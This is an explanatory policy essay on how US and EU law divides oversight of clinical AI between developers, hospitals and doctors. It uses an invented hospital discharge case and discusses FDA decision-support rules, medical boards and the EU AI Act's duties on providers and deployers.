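# Who must oversee AI when the rules bind its developer but not the professional who uses it

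## The chain from developer to professional, and where the rules stop

AI oversight means checking, monitoring, correcting or stopping an AI system before or while people use it. Laws and professional codes assign parts of this work to different parties. Some bind the developer, the organisation that builds a model or an AI product (EU law calls it the provider). Others bind the deployer, the hospital, law firm or company that uses the system in its own work. The deploying professional is the individual, such as a doctor or lawyer, who reads the output and acts on it. A regulator with power over the developer often has none over the professional. In the professions, an AI output usually has no effect until someone acts on it, so a rule that binds only the developer may not cover the later steps that lead to harm.

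### The discharge case

A patient comes into hospital with a fever and improves over two days. The hospital's electronic records have a built-in assistant that runs on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary prose. On the third morning the doctor asks the assistant whether the patient can go home. The result of a blood culture, which tests for bacteria and takes days, is still pending. The assistant lists the results that have arrived, all of them reassuring, but does not mention the pending culture, and it recommends discharge. The doctor agrees. Two days later the culture grows bacteria, and the patient returns with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

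The case is invented but plausible. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* reports that about 40% of patients leave hospital with at least one test result pending. It opens with a child whose discharging team did not know about a urine culture. In that case, miscommunication between staff meant that nobody followed up the culture, which grew *E. coli*, and the child needed intensive care before recovering.

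Assistants like the one in the example also exist. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe one they built into the records system of a European university hospital. Over a month, 28 physicians in nine specialties held 482 conversations with it, mostly to summarise charts, find information and draft notes. Discharge is another current use. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of ChatGPT and Gemini with the decisions of intensive-care physicians. An article by Kusterbeck on AI in emergency departments gives a nearly identical example to the one above, in which a tool flags a patient with early sepsis and borderline vital signs as fit to leave. Clinicians sometimes let bad advice through. *Safety of a large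 language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that reviewers found harmful model recommendations in 115 of 1,469 encounters at 16 Kenyan clinics, and that 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record.

### What each party can see and change

The recommendation to discharge passes from a model developer to a software vendor, then to the hospital, the doctor and the patient. The model developer and the vendor both count as developers because one builds the model and the other builds the product around it.

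The model developer knows from testing where the model tends to fail, and it can retrain or withdraw the model. But it does not know that a doctor on a particular ward is asking about discharge. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, find this mismatch all along the chain: developers know how their models fail but not how they will eventually be used, and users, who know their own use best, may never learn how the models fail.

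The vendor decides which parts of the chart reach the model and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each question. An instruction to list every pending test before recommending anything would be an easy fix, perhaps the easiest in the whole chain, but the vendor has to know that doctors are asking about discharge. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that other organisations in the chain can also add prompts, and that each can see only its own. Suppose the vendor tells the model to keep answers short and the hospital tells it to give a clear recommendation. Together, these instructions could lead the model to leave out the pending culture.

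The hospital picks the product, sets what staff may use it for, connects it to the laboratory system and can switch it off. But it may not have the expertise to evaluate what it bought, as *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* notes. Its own test results can also become outdated, because a model that runs on someone else's servers can change without notice. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, propose handling this by contract. Failures are also hard to investigate because developers often hold the system logs and performance data that a hospital would need, according to the lawyer Alaap Shah in Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance*.

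Only the doctor both examines the patient and can open the full chart before the patient leaves, so the doctor is the obvious person to catch the missing culture. But the assistant's tidy list of normal results looks complete, which makes the omission harder to notice. *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* warns that model-written summaries can obscure where information came from and what its limits are. The doctor can reject the assistant's answer but can't change how it produces the next one.

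The patient sees the least, and may not know that software played any part in the decision. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in Sub-Saharan Africa, treats that ignorance as a problem for informed consent. According to the paper, accountability stays with a clinician who reviews and endorses an output, and becomes unclear only where no such review takes place. By that standard, the clinician in the discharge case remains accountable.

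A straight line from developer to professional leaves people out. The laboratory supplies the results, and *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* lists laboratory staff among those who may share responsibility when a model misreads those results. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) instead describe a network, in which one company can be upstream of another in one relationship and downstream of it in the next.

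### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) coined the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a given party cannot see. A party generally knows whom it deals with directly and may know whom those partners deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may be unable to find out who is connected to whom or where data goes.

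In the discharge case, the doctor knows the hospital's IT department and probably the name of the vendor. The doctor may not know which company trained the model or which cloud company, if any, runs it. The model developer sees the vendor's account and perhaps knows that the vendor sells to hospitals, but it does not see the doctor.

Cobbe and colleagues stress that even customers who know exactly who made a model typically lack access to it, and often lack information about how its maker trained and tested it. A proper risk assessment requires knowing both how the system was built and the setting in which people use it. They argue that in many cases no party knows enough about both, and they doubt that laws built on risk management suit these chains at all.

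That conclusion seems too strong for some hospitals. Griot and colleagues describe one that ran its model, Qwen3-235B, on its own premises. A hospital that does this can keep the version fixed, store its own logs, and avoid hidden instructions from an outside vendor. It still cannot see how the Chinese company Alibaba trained the model. A hospital that rents a similar assistant through a vendor's cloud gives up much of that control, so how much a hospital can see and control depends partly on whether it runs the model itself or rents it.

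How far accountability reaches along the chain also depends on contracts. A large AI company loses little if one customer leaves, while the customer may rely on the service for its daily work. Cobbe and colleagues describe how this imbalance leads to standard terms that let the company change or withdraw the service and disclaim accountability for what happens through its use. They suggest ways to extend accountability further, such as requiring AI companies to check who their customers are and what they intend, as banks do. Such checks reach only a step or two along the chain. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, adds that information has to travel both ways. A hospital needs information from companies upstream to meet its own legal duties, and it needs a way to report faults to whoever can fix them.

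Outsiders also have trouble seeing the chain. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model developers and searched more than 13,000 public documents for links between organisations. They mapped about 9,700 organisations, but public documents omit private deals, and the map is densest around the large model developers. Such a map will tend to miss links like a hospital's contract with its records vendor.

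### Four kinds of rule

Discussions of hospital AI often confuse different kinds of responsibility. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* criticizes this and gives an example in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed cases. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates regulatory oversight, professional accountability, institutional governance and legal liability. Nearly the same categories apply to the discharge case.

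*Product regulation* applies to the assistant itself and binds its maker. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including those that use AI, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency does the same in the UK. Both can demand evidence about a product and keep it off the market. But not every clinical tool counts as a device. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce SummaryReport and Recommendations 2026* (2026) notes that some clinical decision support, software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient, is outside the FDA's authority.

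*Professional licensing* applies to the doctor. A medical board decides who may practise and can discipline someone who practises badly, but it cannot order a vendor to rewrite a prompt. Because the boards license only doctors, this may explain why the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US licensing bodies, emphasised physicians in its principles on AI. Law360, a legal news service, reported that Ehrenfeld, speaking for the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that the principles would make the physician solely liable for harm. The AMA wants shared liability. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians, and thought that some liability should fall on hospitals that buy or implement AI poorly.

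*Duties on organisations* apply to the hospital as an institution and cover how it buys software, trains staff, handles data and investigates incidents. Some come from statute and others from accreditation. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, predicts that the guidance will inform what counts as reasonable care. A doctor facing a lawsuit could cite the guidance to argue that responsibility lay with the hospital.

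*Liability* is the obligation to compensate someone after harm has occurred. In a negligence claim over the discharge, a court would ask whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable professional would have done. The patient might also sue the hospital or the vendor, so a court, unlike a medical board, can in principle examine several links of the chain together. It can do so only after the patient has been harmed and has sued.

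Several regulators can oversee the same product. Brown gives the British example of a tool that reads lung X-rays for signs of cancer and contains another company's voice-recognition model. The medicines regulator assesses the tool's safety, the Information Commissioner's Office looks at personal data, and the Care Quality Commission assesses the hospital's care. The Commission can ask to see documents about the models inside the tool. Reading them helps, but much less than testing the product would.

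### Three patterns

Which of these rules apply, and to whom, varies by field.

| Setting | Who examines the product? | Who governs its use? | What can go unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | A device regulator, if the product counts as a device | Mostly the profession and the hospital | How doctors use the product on real patients |
| Law | No regulator examines a general-purpose model for legal work | Courts and bar authorities, through the lawyer's duties | Whether the model is fit for legal work |
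| Many companies | No regulator specific to the product | No licensing body; the company sets its own rules | The product and its use |

The entry for law follows from the nature of general-purpose models, which developers do not build for one task. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and help with code, and that each use brings its own risks. A rule aimed at the model can target little except technical properties, such as its size or the computing power behind it, which are often poor proxies for harm. They recommend regulating uses instead. For law, that means relying on the lawyer's existing duties. An ordinary company whose employees use a chatbot to answer customers may have no equivalent duties, although contract law and general liability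 still apply.

The table is a simplification. If the discharge assistant falls outside the definition of a device, then medicine looks much more like law, with a licensed professional using a product that no regulator has examined. The EU's AI Act also does not fit the table's rows, because it gives duties to deployers of certain high-risk systems. A few rules written for other purposes apply to professionals directly. According to the AMA, the final version of a US anti-discrimination rule required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms.

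### The gap

Several writers call the result an accountability vacuum. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes developers who insist their systems are merely tools and deployers who point to the vendor's marketing, and concludes that responsibility effectively belongs to no one. But according to the same passage, clinicians are liable however they treat the algorithm's advice, so the law does hold someone responsible. Agyei uses "vacuum" more carefully, for duties that nobody has clearly assigned or put into practice, and adds that this does not mean law is wholly absent.

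The gap in oversight is only partial, because the professional is still subject to licensing rules and negligence law. But no body can look at the product and its use together. The body that examines the product cannot govern its use, which falls to another body that cannot examine the product.

A small change to the discharge case shows why that matters. Suppose the assistant mentioned pending results every time in the vendor's tests, because the test charts marked them as pending. This hospital's laboratory system sends nothing until a result is final, so the assistant receives no sign that anyone ordered a culture. After months of use, the doctor relies on the assistant to list what is outstanding. A product regulator that repeated the vendor's tests would conclude that the product works. A medical board could discipline the doctor for not opening the laboratory page, but the next doctor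 on the ward would get the same kind of summary.

Reed and colleagues describe risks of this type, which arise from interactions between several parties' technologies and may stay hidden until the system is in use. The hospital is best placed to find this one if it has the logs and someone is assigned to look. Neither US nor EU rules settle who that should be. Mourão and Juliasse point out that the FDA's framework does not specify how hospitals should allocate accountability for specific failures. They also note that the AI Act's duties on deployers include human oversight and monitoring, but do not require a hospital to name in advance who answers for each foreseeable failure of a particular tool.

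## Medicine: a regulator of products that does not regulate doctors

Even if the discharge assistant counts as a medical device, the FDA has authority only over its vendor. The agency cannot order a doctor to open the full chart before the patient leaves, or discipline one who never does. Congress set this limit deliberately, and later made the doctor's judgment a reason to exempt some software from FDA review altogether.

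### The practice-of-medicine limit

Congress regulates medical products under its constitutional power over commerce between the states. The Tenth Amendment leaves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government, and states use these powers to license doctors. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* (Thompson and Snyder, 2023) traces the FDA's limits to this division and argues that Congress wrote its understanding of the division into the law on devices.

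Section 396 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024), dates from 1997 and is one paragraph long. It protects a practitioner's authority to use any lawfully sold device "for any condition or disease", provided that the patient is genuinely under that practitioner's care. It also preserves the FDA's existing power to restrict how a device is sold, distributed or labelled, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses. These limits apply to the product and the people who sell it, and do not give the FDA a say in what the doctor decides.

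This is why doctors may lawfully use a product off-label, that is, for a purpose outside its authorised labelling. Suppose the FDA clears a program that predicts sepsis in adults, and a doctor runs it on a twelve-year-old. The doctor has broken no FDA rule, although a malpractice court may ask whether the choice was reasonable. The vendor may not advertise the program for children. But under the FDA's regulation on intended use, a vendor's knowledge that doctors use its cleared device off-label does not by itself give the device a new intended use.

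That last point is more awkward for software than for a scalpel, because a vendor that hosts its program in the cloud may be able to see patients' ages in its logs and could block the use with a simple age check. Section 396 does not require an age check, but the FDA could probably ask for one when it reviews the program, since the check is a feature of the product and not an order to the doctor.

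Doctors also write software. Under FDA rules, licensed practitioners who make or alter a device solely for their own practice do not have to register as manufacturers. Thompson and Snyder repeat the agency's example of a "Dr. XYZ" who builds an app that records heart readings through a patient's phone. Colleagues in the same group practice may also give the app to their patients, but promoting it to doctors elsewhere makes Dr. XYZ a manufacturer.

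Thompson and Snyder think the FDA can regulate a hospital that hires engineers to build a discharge assistant, partly because some states forbid corporations to practise medicine, so the medical board has no authority over the hospital. They also point out that the FDA treated hospitals that cleaned and reused single-use devices as manufacturers, a view Congress endorsed in 2002. The argument is good, but the history supports it less consistently than it seemed to in 2023. They also cited the FDA's plan to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use, and a federal court in Texas struck down the resulting rule in March 2025.

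### What state medical boards expect

The FDA does not regulate how doctors practice, so that job falls to the state medical boards. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards adopted the AI principles that the AMA objected to. Under them, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. A doctor who follows a recommendation should be able to explain why it was right for the patient. Following it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well.

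That is a real oversight duty, and it falls to the person who can open the patient's chart. But the federation cannot bind its member boards, and a board typically acts only after a complaint about one doctor. Boards also have little to offer in overseeing the product. According to Thompson and Snyder, nothing in the boards' structure or legal mandate suggests that reviewing software is their job.

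The boundary between state and federal power is less rigid than the constitutional argument implies. Congress has set federal standards for the staff of mammography facilities, and Utah has used its own authority to run pilots of autonomous prescribing. The AMA's chief executive criticised those pilots in an op-ed, which Henry describes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The AMA wants the boundary kept, and in a press release it distinguished AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine.

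### Four criteria for leaving software alone

US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use. A product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whatever technology it contains. Read literally, this definition would cover much ordinary hospital software. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, therefore excluded several kinds of software, including some clinical decision support. Decision support software is excluded only if it meets all four criteria that the law firm Covington lists in its analysis of the FDA's guidance.

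| Criterion | What the software must be for | The discharge assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Something other than analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors | Probably passes, because it reads results already in the chart |
| 2 | Displaying, analysing or printing medical information | Passes |
| 3 | Supporting or giving recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Probably passes, but a single recommendation causes trouble |
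| 4 | Letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation | Doubtful |

The first three criteria sort products by their inputs, outputs and users. The fourth depends instead on what the users can do. The maker must intend professionals to be able to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not "rely primarily" on it when making a decision about a patient.

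Regulators test a pacemaker because no doctor can judge its circuits at the bedside. A program that recommends a lower dose is closer to a textbook if it shows the kidney result and the guideline behind the advice, because the doctor can review them and disagree. Sending every such program through device review would be expensive and might add little, and doctors have always used reference works that no regulator approved.

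The doctor's ability to check the product is the legal reason for not regulating it. But the criterion concerns only the maker's purpose. It does not require doctors to review anything, and it would be strange if it did, given section 396. Nor does it require hospitals to give doctors time for review. A maker generally decides for itself whether its program qualifies, and needs no FDA ruling before selling it. The exemption therefore depends on a check that device law does not require, so any duty to perform it has to come from the medical board, the hospital or negligence law.

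The discharge case shows a second difficulty. Every result the assistant lists is correct, so a doctor will not find the pending culture by reviewing the stated basis, however carefully. To catch the omission, the doctor has to search the chart independently, which is the work the assistant was meant to save.

Older rule-based programs can display the rule they applied, but when a language model explains its advice, the explanation is more text from the same model and may not match how the model arrived at the advice. A doctor can still check the explanation against the patient's records and the medical literature, and often that will be enough. But the doctor is then reviewing whether the advice is defensible, which is not quite the same as reviewing its basis.

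The fourth criterion probably works well for a dosing calculator. It works less well when the software uses more of the chart than the doctor has time to read, because the doctor's review is then weakest where the software is most useful.

### What changed in January 2026

Much depends on how the FDA interprets the criteria. On January 6, 2026, it issued revised guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which replaced the 2022 version. Guidance does not bind courts or companies, but developers build products around it.

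The biggest change concerns programs that give one recommendation instead of a list. In 2022 the FDA noted that the third criterion refers to "recommendations", in the plural, and concluded that a program offering one specific diagnosis or treatment was a device. Developers seemed to need a list of options even when only one was medically sensible. The agency still reads the statute that way, but it now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that gives a single recommendation if only that one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) gives the FDA's example of software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use.

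Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. The FDA still considers the program a device but chooses not to act, so a later commissioner could change course without asking Congress. The FDA also did not define "clinically appropriate", as both law-firm analyses point out. This matters a lot for the discharge assistant, because discharge may be the only sensible option for one patient, while for the next, with a culture pending, another night in hospital is at least as reasonable. The vendor has to decide whether its product qualifies before it has seen either patient.

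Other changes are smaller:

- The 2022 guidance excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion. The FDA now considers urgency mainly under the fourth, on the ground that a doctor in a hurry may be unable to review the basis independently. It still has not defined "time-critical".
- Routine vital signs taken at separate visits or checks generally do not form a "pattern" under the first criterion. Continuous monitoring still might.
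- A program may draft a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings, again under enforcement discretion, provided it does not analyse the image itself and a professional remains involved.
- Makers have more freedom in how they explain a recommendation. A description of the program's general approach may be enough, where the earlier text pointed towards details of its logic, data and validation.

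The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions is the closest it comes to admitting that a professional's presence is not always a safeguard. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong, and the law firm Cooley uses the term in the title of its analysis, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A doctor with only seconds to decide has little chance to resist this bias, and one with many patients to see may not have much more, but the guidance does not treat a heavy workload as making a decision time-critical.

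Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, defended the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and wrote that the agency would get out of the way of tools that doctors find useful. The better argument for the change is that the 2022 version could make products worse. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner, had warned that developers might deliberately limit their products to avoid costly device regulation. A program that adds inferior options to its answer for legal reasons does not help the doctor and probably does not help the patient. Critics also thought the 2022 version went beyond what Congress had written, and Thompson and Snyder mention two formal petitions against it, one from their own firm.

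Objections to the 2026 version have been more about process and vagueness. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA published it without seeking public comment, which the paper calls unusual for changes that were more than minor. Covington found that the document does not address AI, in particular chatbots for clinicians, despite the way the agency had presented it. A more substantive worry is that the FDA relaxed its position on single answers while still relying on the doctor's independent review. A single answer does not prompt a doctor to compare options, as a list at least does, and a language model asked one question tends to give one answer.

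Covington does not see a fundamental deregulatory shift in this, and judging by the text alone, that seems right. The practical effect could be larger if vendors of language-model products take its silence on AI as permission.

### A cleared product and an ordinary chatbot

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most do not use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or audio. One exception is a product from UpDoc, a clinical AI company. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that UpDoc received a clearance letter dated December 23, 2025 and announced it on June 25, 2026. The company describes the product as the first software device with a language model that talks to patients.

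UpDoc's software manages medication for people with type 2 diabetes. A clinician specifies a treatment plan, the patient reports data to the software by voice or chat, and the software gives the patient new instructions under that plan. UpDoc used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The exemption for decision support did not apply because its third criterion covers only recommendations to health professionals.

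A doctor might instead ask a general-purpose chatbot how to change the insulin dose of a patient with diabetes. The chatbot can answer this question, as well as thousands of others that UpDoc's software was not built to handle. But if its developer does not intend or market it for medical use, it is probably not a medical device, and a doctor asking it a medical question does not change the developer's intent. This use is not "off-label" either, because the chatbot has no authorised medical label.

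| | UpDoc's diabetes software | General-purpose chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who reads the output | The patient | The doctor |
| Range of advice | One condition, under a plan that a clinician set | Almost anything the doctor asks |
| FDA review before use | Yes | Generally none |
| Who answers for the medical decision | The clinician who set the plan, with the maker answerable for the device | The doctor, under state licensing and negligence law |

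UpDoc's narrow product went through review and the broader chatbot did not, because a professional stands between the chatbot and the patient but need not check each instruction UpDoc's software gives. Whether this justifies the difference depends on how well the professional filters out bad advice. At the Kenyan clinics, more than half of the harmful recommendations that reviewers identified ended up in the final record.

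A chatbot built and marketed for doctors, such as the discharge assistant, falls between these two cases, and it is the product vendors most want to sell to hospitals. Its maker plainly has a medical purpose, so it avoids regulation only if the exemption applies. The January guidance does not explain how such a product could satisfy the fourth criterion.

The FDA's clearance covers UpDoc's device for its stated use, but it does not show that a clinician's plan suits the patient. It also does not define which actions the software may take alone and which need a physician, or document how that oversight works. McGuireWoods advises health-care providers to do both.

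### Duties on users, and what users are told

Federal health law does bind doctors in one respect. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals and medical practices. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions, so the ban applies whether or not the FDA regards the tool as a device.

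The rule requires a provider to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Both duties are ongoing and took effect on May 1, 2025. What counts as reasonable depends on circumstances such as whether the developer supplied information about the tool and the provider's size and resources, so a large teaching hospital would have to do more than a doctor practising alone.

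In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi vacated the rule's provisions on gender identity, but not the duty on decision tools. That duty is narrow, and would help the patient with the missing culture only if the assistant failed in a way linked to a protected trait. It also suits a risk score with a short list of inputs better than a language model, which processes age and sex in nearly every note and has no such list to inspect.

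A provider therefore needs to know what is inside the tool, and a second rule was meant to supply that information. The federal office that certifies electronic health records adopted the "model card" rule, nicknamed after the short documents that describe AI models. Since January 2025, developers of certified records systems have had to show users certain facts about each predictive tool they supply with the system, including its purpose, known risks, training data, test results, and whether it uses traits such as race or sex. The rule binds the developer in order to inform the hospital and the doctor.

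In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the model card requirement as part of a broad deregulatory package. The requirement stays in the regulations until a final rule removes it, so hospitals that depend on the cards should check whether that rule has been issued.

After repeal, hospitals would still have an anti-discrimination duty to find out which tools use protected traits, but developers would no longer have a federal duty to disclose this. Large hospitals could demand the information by contract. A small clinic, which buys on the vendor's standard terms, could only ask for it, with no assurance of an answer. The clinic could argue in its defence that the developer told it nothing, but that would do little to help the patient.

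### The 2026 consultation

The FDA has begun to ask how it should handle generative AI but has not yet decided. On August 18, 2026, its device centre published a discussion paper and invited comments until October 19. The centre's director, Michelle Tarver, said in the announcement that patients and clinicians deserve an approach that keeps pace with the technology (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It also does not address whether its ideas fit within the FDA's existing legal powers, according to the agency's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

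The discussion paper's central idea is to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by how bad the consequences are if someone relies on a wrong output. The discharge assistant would fall in the middle on the first dimension, because it recommends but does not act, and high on the second. However, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the discussion paper does not say which generative AI functions are devices, and how the FDA would treat the assistant depends on that.

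The paper goes further on the companies that supply AI models to device makers. Many products run on such a model, and the FDA's position is that the device maker must evaluate the finished device. The paper asks what contracts or technical controls could help device makers notice and respond when the underlying model changes. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, which device makers could then cite, with permission, in their own applications. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show safety and effectiveness. Filing could give the FDA information about the model that the device maker cannot see. But developers could choose not to file, and the proposal includes no way to pass the information on to the hospital.

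The FDA has also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That monitoring takes place where doctors use the product, so the change would make the agency more dependent on hospitals. In its earlier *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association supported using the existing clearance routes for AI but saw gaps in evaluation after deployment.

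At a meeting on generative AI, the FDA's outside advisers also debated whether manufacturers or the health systems that deploy the products were accountable, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, given that it does not regulate medical practice. Peter Elkin, a professor of biomedical informatics, thought local governance probably mattered more than national.

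RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments came in. The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation, which few respondents would oppose. Its other positions from 2026 are more specific. *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* (Pierce, 2026) reports that the AMA wants AI tools to be explainable and to show the evidence behind their output, so that physicians can evaluate them. These features would make the fourth criterion's independent review more than a formality. At the end of October, the AMA also published a framework for sharing responsibility when clinical AI fails (Muoio, 2026, *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*).

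Other groups representing providers were blunter. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they urged the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. They are right about performance in testing. The argument is weaker for failures that arise inside one hospital, such as those caused by the laboratory system that sends nothing until a result is final, because the maker may never see them.

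In January 2025 AdvaMed, the main lobby group for US device makers, argued that the FDA already had sufficient powers to regulate generative AI both before and after a product reaches the market. The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). AdvaMed's position had softened slightly by February 2026, when it responded to a separate federal request for information about AI. It asked the government to uphold the FDA's existing approach to risk while "adapting when needed" for new technologies (AdvaMed, 2026). Device companies similarly asked the FDA to rely on the quality-management rules that already bind manufacturers for monitoring, and not create a new framework (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*).

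Doctors and device makers thus both favour regulation based on risk, and differ mainly over how much of it the FDA still has to develop. Their disagreement concerns products that already count as devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two-dimensional approach to risk, but asked the agency not to treat tools outside the statutory definition of "device" as devices. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on the ward would then remain outside the framework, however strict its rules were.

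## How AI laws divide duties between developers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both the vendor of a discharge assistant and the hospital that buys it, whereas the FDA's authority stops at the vendor. The Act puts few duties on the individual doctor, and the duties that matter most to a hospital do not apply yet. California and New York chose to regulate a narrower group, the few companies that build the largest models. Colorado tried to bind deployers as well as developers, but then retreated.

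### Who counts as a deployer

The Act defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A self-employed doctor who buys a diagnostic program for a private practice is therefore a deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows no change to this definition.

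When a hospital employs a doctor, the hospital is normally the deployer. The European Commission has explained that authority over a system means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how people use it. Employees who act within company procedures are not deployers, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. A doctor who owns a practice can therefore have different obligations from an employed doctor who uses the same program on similar patients.

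Chatbots make it harder to tell who the deployer is. If a hospital forbids public chatbots and a doctor pastes a patient's chart into one from a personal account, the doctor may well be the deployer, because the hospital never decided to deploy the chatbot and the doctor is not following its procedures. This would have the odd result that an employed doctor comes under the Act only by breaking the hospital's rules.

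### Which medical systems are high-risk

A deployer's main duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring or the emergency triage of patients. Others are high-risk because they are products that need an outside assessment under existing EU safety law, or because they help keep such products safe. Many medical devices fall into this group. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that an algorithm that reads scans to flag disease would count, but a simple device that its maker certifies would not. The discharge assistant is probably high-risk too, because EU device law generally requires outside assessment of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

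Under the European Commission's guidelines, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person, such as a doctor, is involved in the decision (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?*, 2026). This rule is nearly the opposite of the US exemption for decision support, and it seems sounder because the US exemption relies on a review that nobody has to perform.

### Instructions, oversight and use

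For high-risk systems, three articles divide the work between vendor and hospital. The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the vendor must tell the hospital. The instructions for use must give the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or endanger health. They must also describe the human oversight measures and, where appropriate, specify the input data the system needs.

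Those measures come from the European Commission's *Article 14*, which requires the vendor to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The vendor can build in a safeguard, such as a screen that withholds the recommendation until the doctor has opened the list of ordered tests. It can also identify measures for the hospital to carry out, such as a second review for patients who recently had a fever. Either way, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and disregard its output, and stop the system. Article 14 also explicitly requires the vendor to help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

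The European Commission's *Article 26* then requires the hospital to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may endanger patients even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities.

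These articles could catch a failure that US device law does not address. In one version of the discharge case, the laboratory sends only final results. Article 13 might require the vendor to specify that the assistant needs a feed of ordered tests. Article 26 requires the hospital to ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A hospital that compared the vendor's specification with its own feed would find the fault before the first patient went home. A lawyer could still argue that the phrase covers only the quality of the data the system receives, not missing data.

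The employed doctor is almost absent from this scheme. The vendor must make it possible to reject an answer, and the hospital must appoint someone competent to reject it, but nothing in the three articles obliges the doctor to look for pending tests. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it breaches no personal duty under the Act, though national licensing and negligence law still apply. The hospital might be in breach if it trains an overseer well but then expects that person to clear forty charts in a morning, because it has arguably not provided the "support" that Article 26 requires.

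Article 14 covers design, but the resulting oversight measures go into the instructions, which Article 26 obliges the hospital to follow. The vendor and the hospital are therefore responsible for the same measures under different articles. Some lawyers may still read Article 14 as binding developers alone. Constantino (2025) rejects that reading in *Accountable AI*, arguing that requiring only one party to comply defeats the purpose of human oversight. That argument goes slightly further than the text supports.

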